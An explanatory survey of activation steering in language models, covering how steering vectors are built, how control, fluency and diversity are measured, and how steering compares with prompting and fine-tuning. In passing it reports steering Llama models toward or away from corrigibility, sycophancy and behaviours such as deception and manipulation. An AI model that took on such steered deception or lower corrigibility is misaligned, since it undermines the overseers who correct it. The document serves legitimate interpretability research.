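# The trade-off between control and text quality when language models are steered through their internal representations

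## What is steering through internal representations?

Steering techniques change how a language model writes by altering the intermediate numbers it computes, without changing the prompt or the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training). In the most common version, a researcher finds a list of numbers that represents a concept or trait, such as weddings, flattery or the refusal of harmful requests, and adds a multiple of it to the model's internal state while the model generates text. A larger multiple usually makes the concept or trait more obvious in the output, but past some point it also makes the text worse.

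### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the computation in stages. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one its number in the vocabulary; in Braun's example, "cat" becomes 1777. A lookup table learned in training turns each number into a vector, a list that often has more than a thousand entries. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token's vector separately. After the final layer, a prediction head converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The system selects one token, appends it to the text, and runs again.

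Each layer computes a change to the vector it receives for each token and adds that change to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Anything a researcher adds to it at layer 13 is therefore still in it at layer 14, and every later layer computes with it. The residual stream's value for one token at one layer is that token's activation, written h from here on. In GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model used in some of the early steering work, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

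The usual explanation for why adding a vector has a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, with the distance along a direction giving the strength of the concept. Researchers found something like this in word vectors years ago, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun separates a weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts are roughly directions) from a strong one (nearly all are), and judges the strong one almost certainly false for current architectures. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations* that steering needs only approximate linearity, in enough places to be useful.

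### The basic intervention

The whole method fits on one line:

h' = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h' is the activation passed to later layers in place of h. A negative α steers the model away from the target. Setting α to zero leaves the model unchanged.

The simplest way to get v is to subtract one set of activations from another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method they called activation addition. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model processed other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. A second vector, for weddings, raised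 the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding words from about 2% without steering to more than 90% at the best layer.

One pair of prompts is a noisy basis for a vector, though, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Their procedure has become a standard starting point:

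1. Choose a layer. They tried every layer of two models from Meta's Llama 2 family and kept the ones with the largest effect: layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. (The best layer depends on the model and the target. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector peaked at layer 6.)
2. Collect activations on texts with and without the target. Each pair is the same multiple-choice question twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. The activation comes from that final letter, because attention has by then brought in information from everything before it, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains.
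3. Subtract the means. With N pairs, v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻), where a⁺ and a⁻ are the two activations of a pair. This equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones, hence the name "difference of means". Topic and wording are the same in both halves of a pair, so most of their contribution cancels.
4. Add αv to the activation of every token after the user's prompt, while the model generates its answer.

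On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (the one that accepts correction from the model's operators) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. On the same kind of test, steering hardly changed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The probability was 0.63 without steering and 0.60 at α = 1, a slight change in the wrong direction. Steering for sycophancy seemed to work better in free text. With a multiplier of 2, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed that eating only dessert was a great idea, and with −2 it declined to recommend it. So a vector built from the right examples may still fail on a given test, and Braun notes that even vectors that work well on average have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs.

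### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the target feature lay along the first of them, so that v = (1, 0). With α = 2, steering gives

h' = (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4).

The addition lengthens the activation from 5 to √41, about 6.4, and turns it towards v, reducing the angle between them from 53 to 39 degrees. The second coordinate, which stands for everything else the model has computed about the token, is still 4, but it falls from 80% of the activation's length to about 62%. At α = 10, the activation would be (13, 4), and the second coordinate would be about 29% of its length.

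Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and their typical length differs enormously between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an average of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model. A push of length 10 is substantial in that Llama model and negligible in that Qwen model, so comparing values of α across papers requires knowing the lengths of v and h. The average can mislead even within one model. The Qwen model's activations were shorter in its answers (about 840) than in the prompts, so a push of length 1,000 stretched them by a factor of 1.57, rather than the 1.18 predicted from the prompt average. The factor in the toy example is 1.28.

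The formula does not guarantee that h' stays among the activations the model normally produces. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) makes this point about additive steering and, as one safeguard, rescales each steered activation to its original length. Rescaling (5, 4) this way gives about (3.9, 3.1), which keeps the change in direction towards the target but removes the added length.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

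Difference of means requires somebody to name the target in advance and write examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions with no labels at all. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the two halves. The encoder computes a strength fᵢ for each dictionary entry, or feature, by taking a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and setting negative results to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as

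ĥ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, and the penalty is what keeps most features at zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three such networks on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is enough to find interpretable features, but the features don't capture a good deal of what the model computes.

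One can steer with a feature by using its decoder direction, dᵢ, as the steering vector: h' = h + αdᵢ. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the decoder is the natural choice because the encoder's weights are there to detect the feature and may reflect other things too. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) also multiplies this vector by the highest value the feature reached in training, so that α = 1 adds the feature at that strength.

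The alternative is clamping, which overwrites fᵢ with a chosen value c, whatever it was before, and decodes the result. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) the decoded activation simply replaces the original. The version in *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, adds back the part of h that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and the arithmetic then reduces to

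h' = h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.

Clamping in this form is addition with a strength that varies from token to token. The strength is large where the feature is absent and zero where the feature is already at c. In the two-dimensional example, clamping the first coordinate to 5 moves (3, 4) to (5, 4), as adding 2 does. But clamping leaves a token that starts at (5, 4) unchanged, whereas adding 2 would move it to (7, 4).

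According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), a major limitation of contrastive activation addition is that it applies a fixed push regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. This seems to favour clamping, which sets the value to a target, but in the *AxBench* experiments clamping was worse on average than adding. It improved markedly between the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter model. A variant that only raised values below the target made no significant difference.

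Clamping can have large effects. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they held a feature for programming errors at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for code that had no bug. Researchers disagree about whether SAE directions steer as well as simpler ones. *AxBench* found that they steer less well than difference of means, and *Steering LLMs?* defends them in reply.

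### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting changes the text a model receives, while fine-tuning continues training and changes the weights. Steering changes neither, so it is easy to switch off or adjust between answers. It also takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model took ten minutes on two. The approaches can also be combined. In their 13-billion-parameter model, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asking for corrigible behaviour raised the 0.57 above to 0.79, and using the prompt and vector together raised it to 0.93.

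Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction as the product of two thin matrices, W' = W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 65,536 if B has eight columns and A has eight rows. The correction can be removed, but unlike a steering vector, it changes the weights, and it takes gradient-based training to produce.

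Fine-tuning also separates base models from instruction-tuned models. A base model has only learned to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, and it has behaviors, such as refusing some requests, that the base model may lack. GPT-2-XL is a base model, while Llama 2 Chat and Claude 3 Sonnet are instruction-tuned. A steering result on one kind of model is weak evidence about the other until someone has tested both.

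Ostermann and colleagues trace steering to image generators, where moving along a direction in the internal space changed a face's expression, and to a "sentiment neuron" in a text model, which researchers found in 2017 and could set to a chosen value. By 2022 Subramani and colleagues were computing steering vectors for language models, but each vector required a separate optimisation. Activation addition replaced the optimisation with a subtraction in August 2023, and contrastive activation addition followed that December.

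### Control and its possible price

Controllability is how far steering moves the target feature in the intended direction. Stability is how well the steered model keeps its fluency (natural, well-formed text) and diversity (varied wording within and between outputs). *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) uses similar terms and reports a trait score and a fluency score side by side, because a high score on one does little to predict the other.

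A more mechanical way to see how much an intervention has changed is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the next token:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)],

with the sum running over every token x in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as P puts weight on tokens that Q makes unlikely. Say the unsteered model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and steering makes it 0.5 each. The divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one is then 0.51 (in natural logarithms). The other way round it is 0.37, so the order matters. A divergence of zero everywhere would mean that steering had done nothing, which is why the measure is most informative on text where the target ought to make no difference.

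Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall at larger multipliers, so they limited the range they used. According to *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a fixed α tends to give either too little control or less coherent text. The first question is whether control systematically reduces fluency and diversity, or does so only when the vectors are crude and the strengths badly chosen. The second is whether training the steering vector or the model itself can reduce this loss.

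## How are control, fluency and diversity measured?

Researchers evaluating steering can easily confuse three quantities: how strongly the target feature is represented inside the model, how clearly it appears in the text, and how good the text is. A method can strengthen the internal representation without making the feature clearer in the text, or make the feature clearer but the text worse.

### Activation inside the model and expression in the text

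Target-feature activation is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the least useful for judging whether steering worked. For a steering vector v of length 1, it is the component of the activation h along v. Adding αv raises that component by exactly α at that layer, whatever the model then writes, so researchers have to check the output to see whether the model expresses the feature.

A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering towards it. *AxBench* tested both abilities on the same concepts. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than a text without it (chance is 0.5). A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, averaged 0.940, and difference of means averaged 0.942. On a steering scale from 0 to 2, explained below, the probe's direction scored 0.098 and difference of means 0.239.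 *AxBench* also chose SAE features by their AUROC on labelled examples, instead of using the feature whose description had supplied the concept. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

One explanation is that some features mainly respond to the model's input and others mainly affect its output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature a score for each role. To list the 20 tokens a feature seems to promote, they passed its decoder direction through the model's final prediction step. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the list's best-ranked token rose, weighted by its rank.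 In two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

A feature at layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the topic, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at excessive strength the model wrote "hair hair hair".

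Arad and colleagues then dropped the features with output scores below 0.1 and repeated the *AxBench* steering test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The average score at layer 20 was 0.546, compared with the 0.191 that *AxBench* had reported, and they describe the improvement from selection as two- to threefold. Part of this gain did not come from selection, because their own run without a filter scored 0.293. They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain why that was higher than the *AxBench* result. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31 (from 0.387 to 0.470). The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose features failed the filter, which were probably harder. Selection still seems to help, but by less than two- to threefold. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated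 Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best ones to pick for steering towards it.

Interpretability is also a weak guide to how useful a sparse autoencoder is for steering. For *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models, with five architectures and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a judge model describe each feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. They measured usefulness by the *AxBench* steering score, averaged over 100 features per autoencoder.

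Kendall's τ measures how well the two rankings agree across all pairs of autoencoders. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. Here τ was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which corresponds to agreement on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, where τ was 0.54, and disappeared among those with 520 or more active features per token.

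Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 52% on average over selection by output score, and τ fell to roughly zero among the selected features. They ranked whole autoencoders, so interpretability and steering might still be linked for single features, but a clear description is at best weak evidence that a feature will steer the model.

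### Ratings by a judge model

For expression and quality in the text itself, the usual instrument is another language model that acts as a judge. In the scheme that *AxBench* popularised, the judge gives each output three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating C covers how well the text incorporates the target, the instruction rating I how well it relates to the user's request, and the fluency rating F how natural the language is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

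O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

with O set to 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, a little below the ordinary average of 1.33. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, where the ordinary average would still be 1.33. The harmonic mean thus stops a method from making up for ruined text with a very visible concept.

A drawback of the harmonic mean is that a zero can have opposite causes. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does a page that only repeats the concept's name. A low average may therefore come from steering that was too weak or too strong, and the separate ratings are needed to tell which. The order of averaging also matters. Suppose one response has ratings of 2, 2 and 0 and another has 0, 2 and 2. Each scores 0, so their mean is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

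*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three criteria on a scale from 0 to 4, and warns that a judge model may be biased, sensitive to the wording of its instructions, and too generous or too harsh about fine detail. Scores of 0.191 and 0.293 for what was meant to be the same experiment are a reason to compare methods within one study rather than across studies.

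### Measures that need no judge

Perplexity is the traditional check on fluency. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Researchers normally compute it with an outside model. Steering changes the steered model's own probabilities, so that model might find its own loops perfectly natural.

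The type-token ratio measures repetition within one text by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. If the model writes the sentence twice, the total doubles to twenty but the number of different words is still six, so the ratio falls to 0.3. Even good prose repeats words like "the" and "of", so the ratio falls as a text gets longer and is only comparable between texts of similar length.

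Distinct-n extends the idea to sequences of n words. It divides the number of different sequences by the total number, so distinct-1 is the type-token ratio. The carrot sentence has nine two-word sequences, six of them different, which gives a distinct-2 of 0.67. If the sentence is written twice, there are nineteen sequences, seven of them different, and distinct-2 falls to 0.37. One can compute distinct-n within each output or over all outputs pooled, and the results can differ greatly. For example, ten identical copies of a well-written paragraph score well when each is measured separately but badly when they are pooled.

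None of these counts notices when outputs make the same point in different words. For that, researchers turn each output into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

S = [2 / (M(M − 1))] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over i < j,

for M outputs with embeddings e₁ to e_M. A higher value means less diversity between outputs. Successful steering pushes it up even when nothing has gone wrong, though, because texts about carrots resemble one another more than texts about anything at all. A fairer baseline than the unsteered model would be a varied set of texts on the same subject.

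### How the measures compare with human judgement

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) compares most of these measures with one another, and the judge with human readers. The tests used base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. The 60 target concepts were ten categories, such as vegetable and clothes, and five members of each, such as carrot and sock.

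The study compared five ways of introducing a concept: prompting, low-rank fine-tuning and three steering methods. The steering methods were contrastive activation addition; inference-time intervention, which adds directions learned by a classifier; and Linear AcT, which learns a linear map from activations without the concept to activations with it. For each combination of model, method and concept, the study generated 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens from a set of 100 short prompts such as "Describe a place". A separate test covered toxicity removal. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model served as the judge, and a 13-billion-parameter one was used to compute perplexities.

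Members of the team rated 1,200 randomly chosen continuations, following the judge's instructions and without knowing which model or method had produced each text. The agreement statistic was linearly weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and counts a two-point disagreement as twice as bad as a one-point one. It was 0.78 for the presence of the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. For toxicity, which they checked on 200 texts, it was 0.86. On fluency, judge and human gave the same rating in about 85% of cases and differed by two points in only 15. (On a shared set of 30 texts, the human raters' agreement with one another averaged 0.82.)

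The judge and the humans agreed poorly on instructions, mostly because of one kind of case. When asked to "Explain a belief", a model would define the word "belief". The judge gave this full marks, but the humans thought it had missed the point. After Macocco and colleagues accounted for this mismatch, agreement on instructions was close to agreement on the other criteria.

To compare the measures that need less computation with the judge's ratings, they averaged every score within each of 48 combinations of model and method, including no intervention, and calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. The similarity between a text's embedding and that of the concept's name correlated at 0.97 with the judge's concept rating. A toxicity classifier did almost as well on the removal task, at 0.96. The similarity between text and prompt correlated at 0.83 with the instruction rating.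 For fluency, the correlation was 0.81 for the type-token ratio and 0 for perplexity.

Some example texts from Macocco and colleagues show how perplexity can fail completely. The type-token ratios below come from counting words, ignoring capitalization. The other figures are from their paper.

| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.3 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
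| A plain statement about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| A storybook sentence about a rabbit | 17.5 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. There is nothing wrong with the question, but it has the highest perplexity because it is short and puts "carrot" in an unusual place. Fine-tuned models also tended to produce ornate sentences, which have high perplexity under an outside model even though they read fluently. Perplexity therefore can't reliably distinguish good text from a loop, or nonsense from an unusual style. Many steering studies have relied on it as their main check on fluency, so their claims to have preserved fluency deserve some caution.

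The third column has a similar problem. The loop is closer to "carrot" than the proper statement about carrots is, so a measure of expression can reward degeneration, even when combined with perplexity. Arad and colleagues chose a steering strength for each feature by maximising the number of target words divided by perplexity, which a loop can make very high. To avoid this, they first excluded any strength that produced more than three target words per text on average.

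Similarity between outputs also closely tracked the judge's concept rating. Macocco and colleagues attribute this partly to the outputs' shared subject and partly to broken outputs that repeat the concept's name. Distinguishing these causes requires also measuring repetition within each text.

The 0.81 for the type-token ratio describes averages over many thousands of texts, so it does not show that the ratio can identify a single bad text. The damage in this experiment was also rather crude, and the ratio is best at telling repetitive loops from normal prose. Where steering worked, it generally reduced fluency, often by making the model repeat the target. It barely affected the instruction-tuned models, whose fluency stayed close to the maximum. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio will be sensitive enough for better methods with subtler effects on fluency. Awkward phrasing, bad grammar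 or a muddled argument may not lower it at all. Text length may also have contributed to the 0.81, since shorter texts tend to have higher ratios regardless of quality, and they note that tuned models, especially after fine-tuning, wrote shorter texts with higher ratios.

### Comparing methods at matched control

Even with perfect measures, two steering methods are hard to compare because each method's results vary with steering strength. A bad method applied weakly can easily produce more fluent text than a good method applied strongly. To address this, researchers can run each method at many strengths and plot stability against control. The best stability a method reaches at each level of control forms a curve called its frontier. One method is clearly better if its frontier is higher throughout. If the frontiers cross, the better choice depends on how much control is needed.

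Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* and traced such curves for the methods with adjustable strength. They also published results for each method at the strength with the best harmonic mean. The table shows five methods on the 2-billion-parameter model with English prompts. All ratings run from 0 to 2, and the changes are relative to the unsteered model.

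| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in instruction rating | Loss in fluency rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR (learned directions at all layers, strength varying by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| HyperSteer (a second network generates the vector) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| S-PSR (A-PSR at one layer) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

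HyperSteer and S-PSR have almost equal control, so their losses in quality are directly comparable, and S-PSR's are much larger. Difference of means has less than half of HyperSteer's control and loses more fluency, but it loses less relevance to the instruction, so which method does better depends on which kind of quality one counts. A-PSR and the prompt are even harder to compare. A-PSR gives more control but loses more quality, and the table doesn't include the prompt's loss at A-PSR's level of control because the prompt has no adjustable strength.

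*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that its version of A-PSR beat prompting and every other method it compared on two parts of *AxBench*. Yang and colleagues also found that A-PSR had a higher *AxBench* score than prompting. But when they combined eleven side effects with equal weight, including losses in fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, no steering method achieved more control than prompting without causing more damage. This does not show that prompting is better at every level of control. The result also depends partly on the equal weights, since the ranking of methods varied from one side effect to another.

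Choosing a single steering strength by the harmonic mean of control and quality sets a relative weighting of the two, and a different weighting can change which method ranks first. Xu and colleagues' results on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model show this for broad sentiment targets, such as sounding enthusiastic. A trained steering vector (RePS) had a concept rating of 3.27 out of 4, against 2.97 for a prompt with three examples, but the prompt had the higher harmonic mean, at 3.35 to 3.21. Both rankings are correct, since the concept rating measures only control and the harmonic mean also includes quality.

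Studies also choose the steering strength differently. *AxBench* tries 14 strengths for each concept, picks the best on five instructions and reports the result on five others. Yang and colleagues pick one strength for each method using the same English prompts on which they report results, and acknowledge that this may inflate the results. A method that needs a different strength for each concept will look worse under the second procedure.

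Another common approach is to compare methods only where text quality stays above a threshold. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, report, for personality and emotion, the highest control each method reaches while fluency and relevance to the prompt both stay above 85 out of 100. This excludes broken text, but it also leaves out most of the curve of control against quality, and the best method can depend on the threshold. Suppose method A reaches a control of 60 at a fluency of 88, and 90 at a fluency of 83, while method B reaches 75 at 86, and 80 at 81. B wins by 75 to 60 with a threshold of 85, but A wins by 90 to 80 with a threshold of 80. Xenos and colleagues report that their method stayed ahead at other thresholds too, which is stronger evidence than a win at 85 alone.

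## Does stronger steering always cost fluency?

Almost all studies that raise the steering strength far enough find that the text gets worse. The results are less consistent on whether moderate strengths harm the text at all, and on whether steering harms it more than asking for the same thing in a prompt.

### Steering compared with prompting

The broadest comparison is SteerScope, the set of tests behind the 23-method study by Yang and colleagues. Nineteen of the methods alter activations, two are prompts and two fine-tune the model. The tests cover 500 concepts, each with 72 pairs of answers to learn from. Of the 15 metrics, one rates how clearly the concept appears, three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on the training examples, and eleven measure side effects, including fluency but not diversity. The other ten side effects are relevance to the instruction, exact instruction-following,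 knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

To combine the eleven, Yang and colleagues take the loss on each one relative to the unsteered model, divide it by the length of that metric's scale, and average the results:

D = (1/11) Σ (loss on metric j) / sⱼ,

where sⱼ is 2 for fluency and relevance, which a judge model rates from 0 to 2, and 1 for everything else. Suppose fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5, accuracy on knowledge questions falls from 0.55 to 0.50, and nothing else changes. Then D = (0.2 + 0.05) / 11, or about 0.023.

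At the strength with the best harmonic mean, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.30 on the 9-billion-parameter model, with D at 0.11 and 0.12. These averages cover all 500 concepts, while the 1.31 given earlier covers 50. No activation method on either model had a higher harmonic mean than the prompt written by a language model.

That result could depend on counting all eleven side effects equally, so Yang and colleagues redrew the weights at random a million times. The prompt counted as unbeaten if no rival had both more control and less damage, even if one did better on one of the two. When every set of weights was equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When the draws favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, the shares were 89% and 92%, so equal weighting doesn't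 explain the result.

The combined score, D, also barely reflects fluency. Even a drop in fluency from 2 to 0 would add only 0.09 to D. A-PSR lost about 0.10 points of fluency on the larger model, which accounts for roughly 0.005 of its D of 0.12. The table therefore lists fluency separately, for the 9-billion-parameter model with English prompts on 50 concepts, and a negative loss there means that fluency improved.

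| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss in fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | −0.03 |
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.09 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| StepODESteer (one step along a learned, non-linear field) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Difference of means with shuffled labels (control) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

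All 19 activation methods lost some fluency on both models, and the losses were often larger with prompts in other languages. The best of the trained methods lost only 0.09 to 0.14 points on a two-point scale, compared with 0.03 for a meaningless vector. The fixed prompt lost no fluency, but it reduced relevance to the instruction by 0.51 points, more than A-PSR's 0.20. Answers stopped at 128 tokens, so the ratings don't cover any damage that begins later in a long text.

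The table also shows that the amount of fluency lost per unit of control varies between methods. StepODESteer lost the most fluency and gained almost no control, while A-PSR gained thirteen times as much control with less than a third of the fluency loss. Increasing the strength of a given method generally increased both control and side effects, but the methods with the most control were often among the least damaging. Yang and colleagues found that methods with trained interventions generally did better than those that take a direction straight from activation statistics or an SAE, perhaps because training gives feedback on how the vector affects the output.

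In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) report a much larger gap between steering and prompting. They built difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for 50 behaviours, including double spacing, neuroticism, deception and impersonating Marie Curie. A judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100. Coherence, which covered logic and fluency, averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models.

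Those averages probably overstate how much sensible steering harms text quality. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20, and coherence approached zero at the top of that range. They say the averages cover all trials but don't say which strengths those trials used. If the highest strengths were included, the gap largely reflects settings nobody would choose. The paper is also inconsistent about which models it prompted, and at least one was a more capable GPT-4 model, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to steering.

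Bas and Novak's comparison of control has the same uncertainty, but the results vary so much by target that a single ranking of steering and prompting would be misleading. Steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, against 87.9 for the prompted Llama model, and 71.3 against 69.4 for misaligned behaviours such as manipulation. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 against 89.1. They suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply the biographical facts that a convincing impersonation requires.

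### Losses on capability benchmarks

A steered model may keep writing fluently while getting worse at the task. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) examined how much control is available when capability may fall only by a set amount. The study used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate reward, in four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

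For each case, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 in the relevant direction. Raj checked capability on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). A strength qualified if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the permitted loss on all three. Raj kept the qualifying strength with the largest effect and tested it on new questions without further adjustment.

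| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases (of 56) with a qualifying strength | Cases that kept both the effect and the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 |

At the one-point limit, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, while the limit on capability held in only 9. Many of the capability failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than a real loss of a point or more in accuracy. Suppose steering changes 90 answers out of 1,500, with 45 going from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged, but the lower confidence bound on the change is more than a point below zero, so that steering strength fails. Raj acknowledges that the results at the strict limit may reflect cautious bounds as well as real losses.

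Staying within the limits on three benchmarks did not protect other abilities. With the strengths chosen under the three-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 percentage points on average. Each case had only 64 of these problems, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how well the steered model predicts sentences that people wrote, rose by 6.6% on average. Unlike the perplexity of generated text, this measure can't be lowered by the model repeating itself, but it is only indirect evidence of how fluently the model writes.

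In a smaller test, Raj had the models write freely in response to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, with the behaviour steered down, not steered and steered up. For 12 of the 288 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the three responses had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1 and made up a sixth of that model's total. Raj removed them before scoring, so the published scores probably exclude some of the worst text. The multiple-choice tests could not have revealed this failure, because the models write no running text in them.

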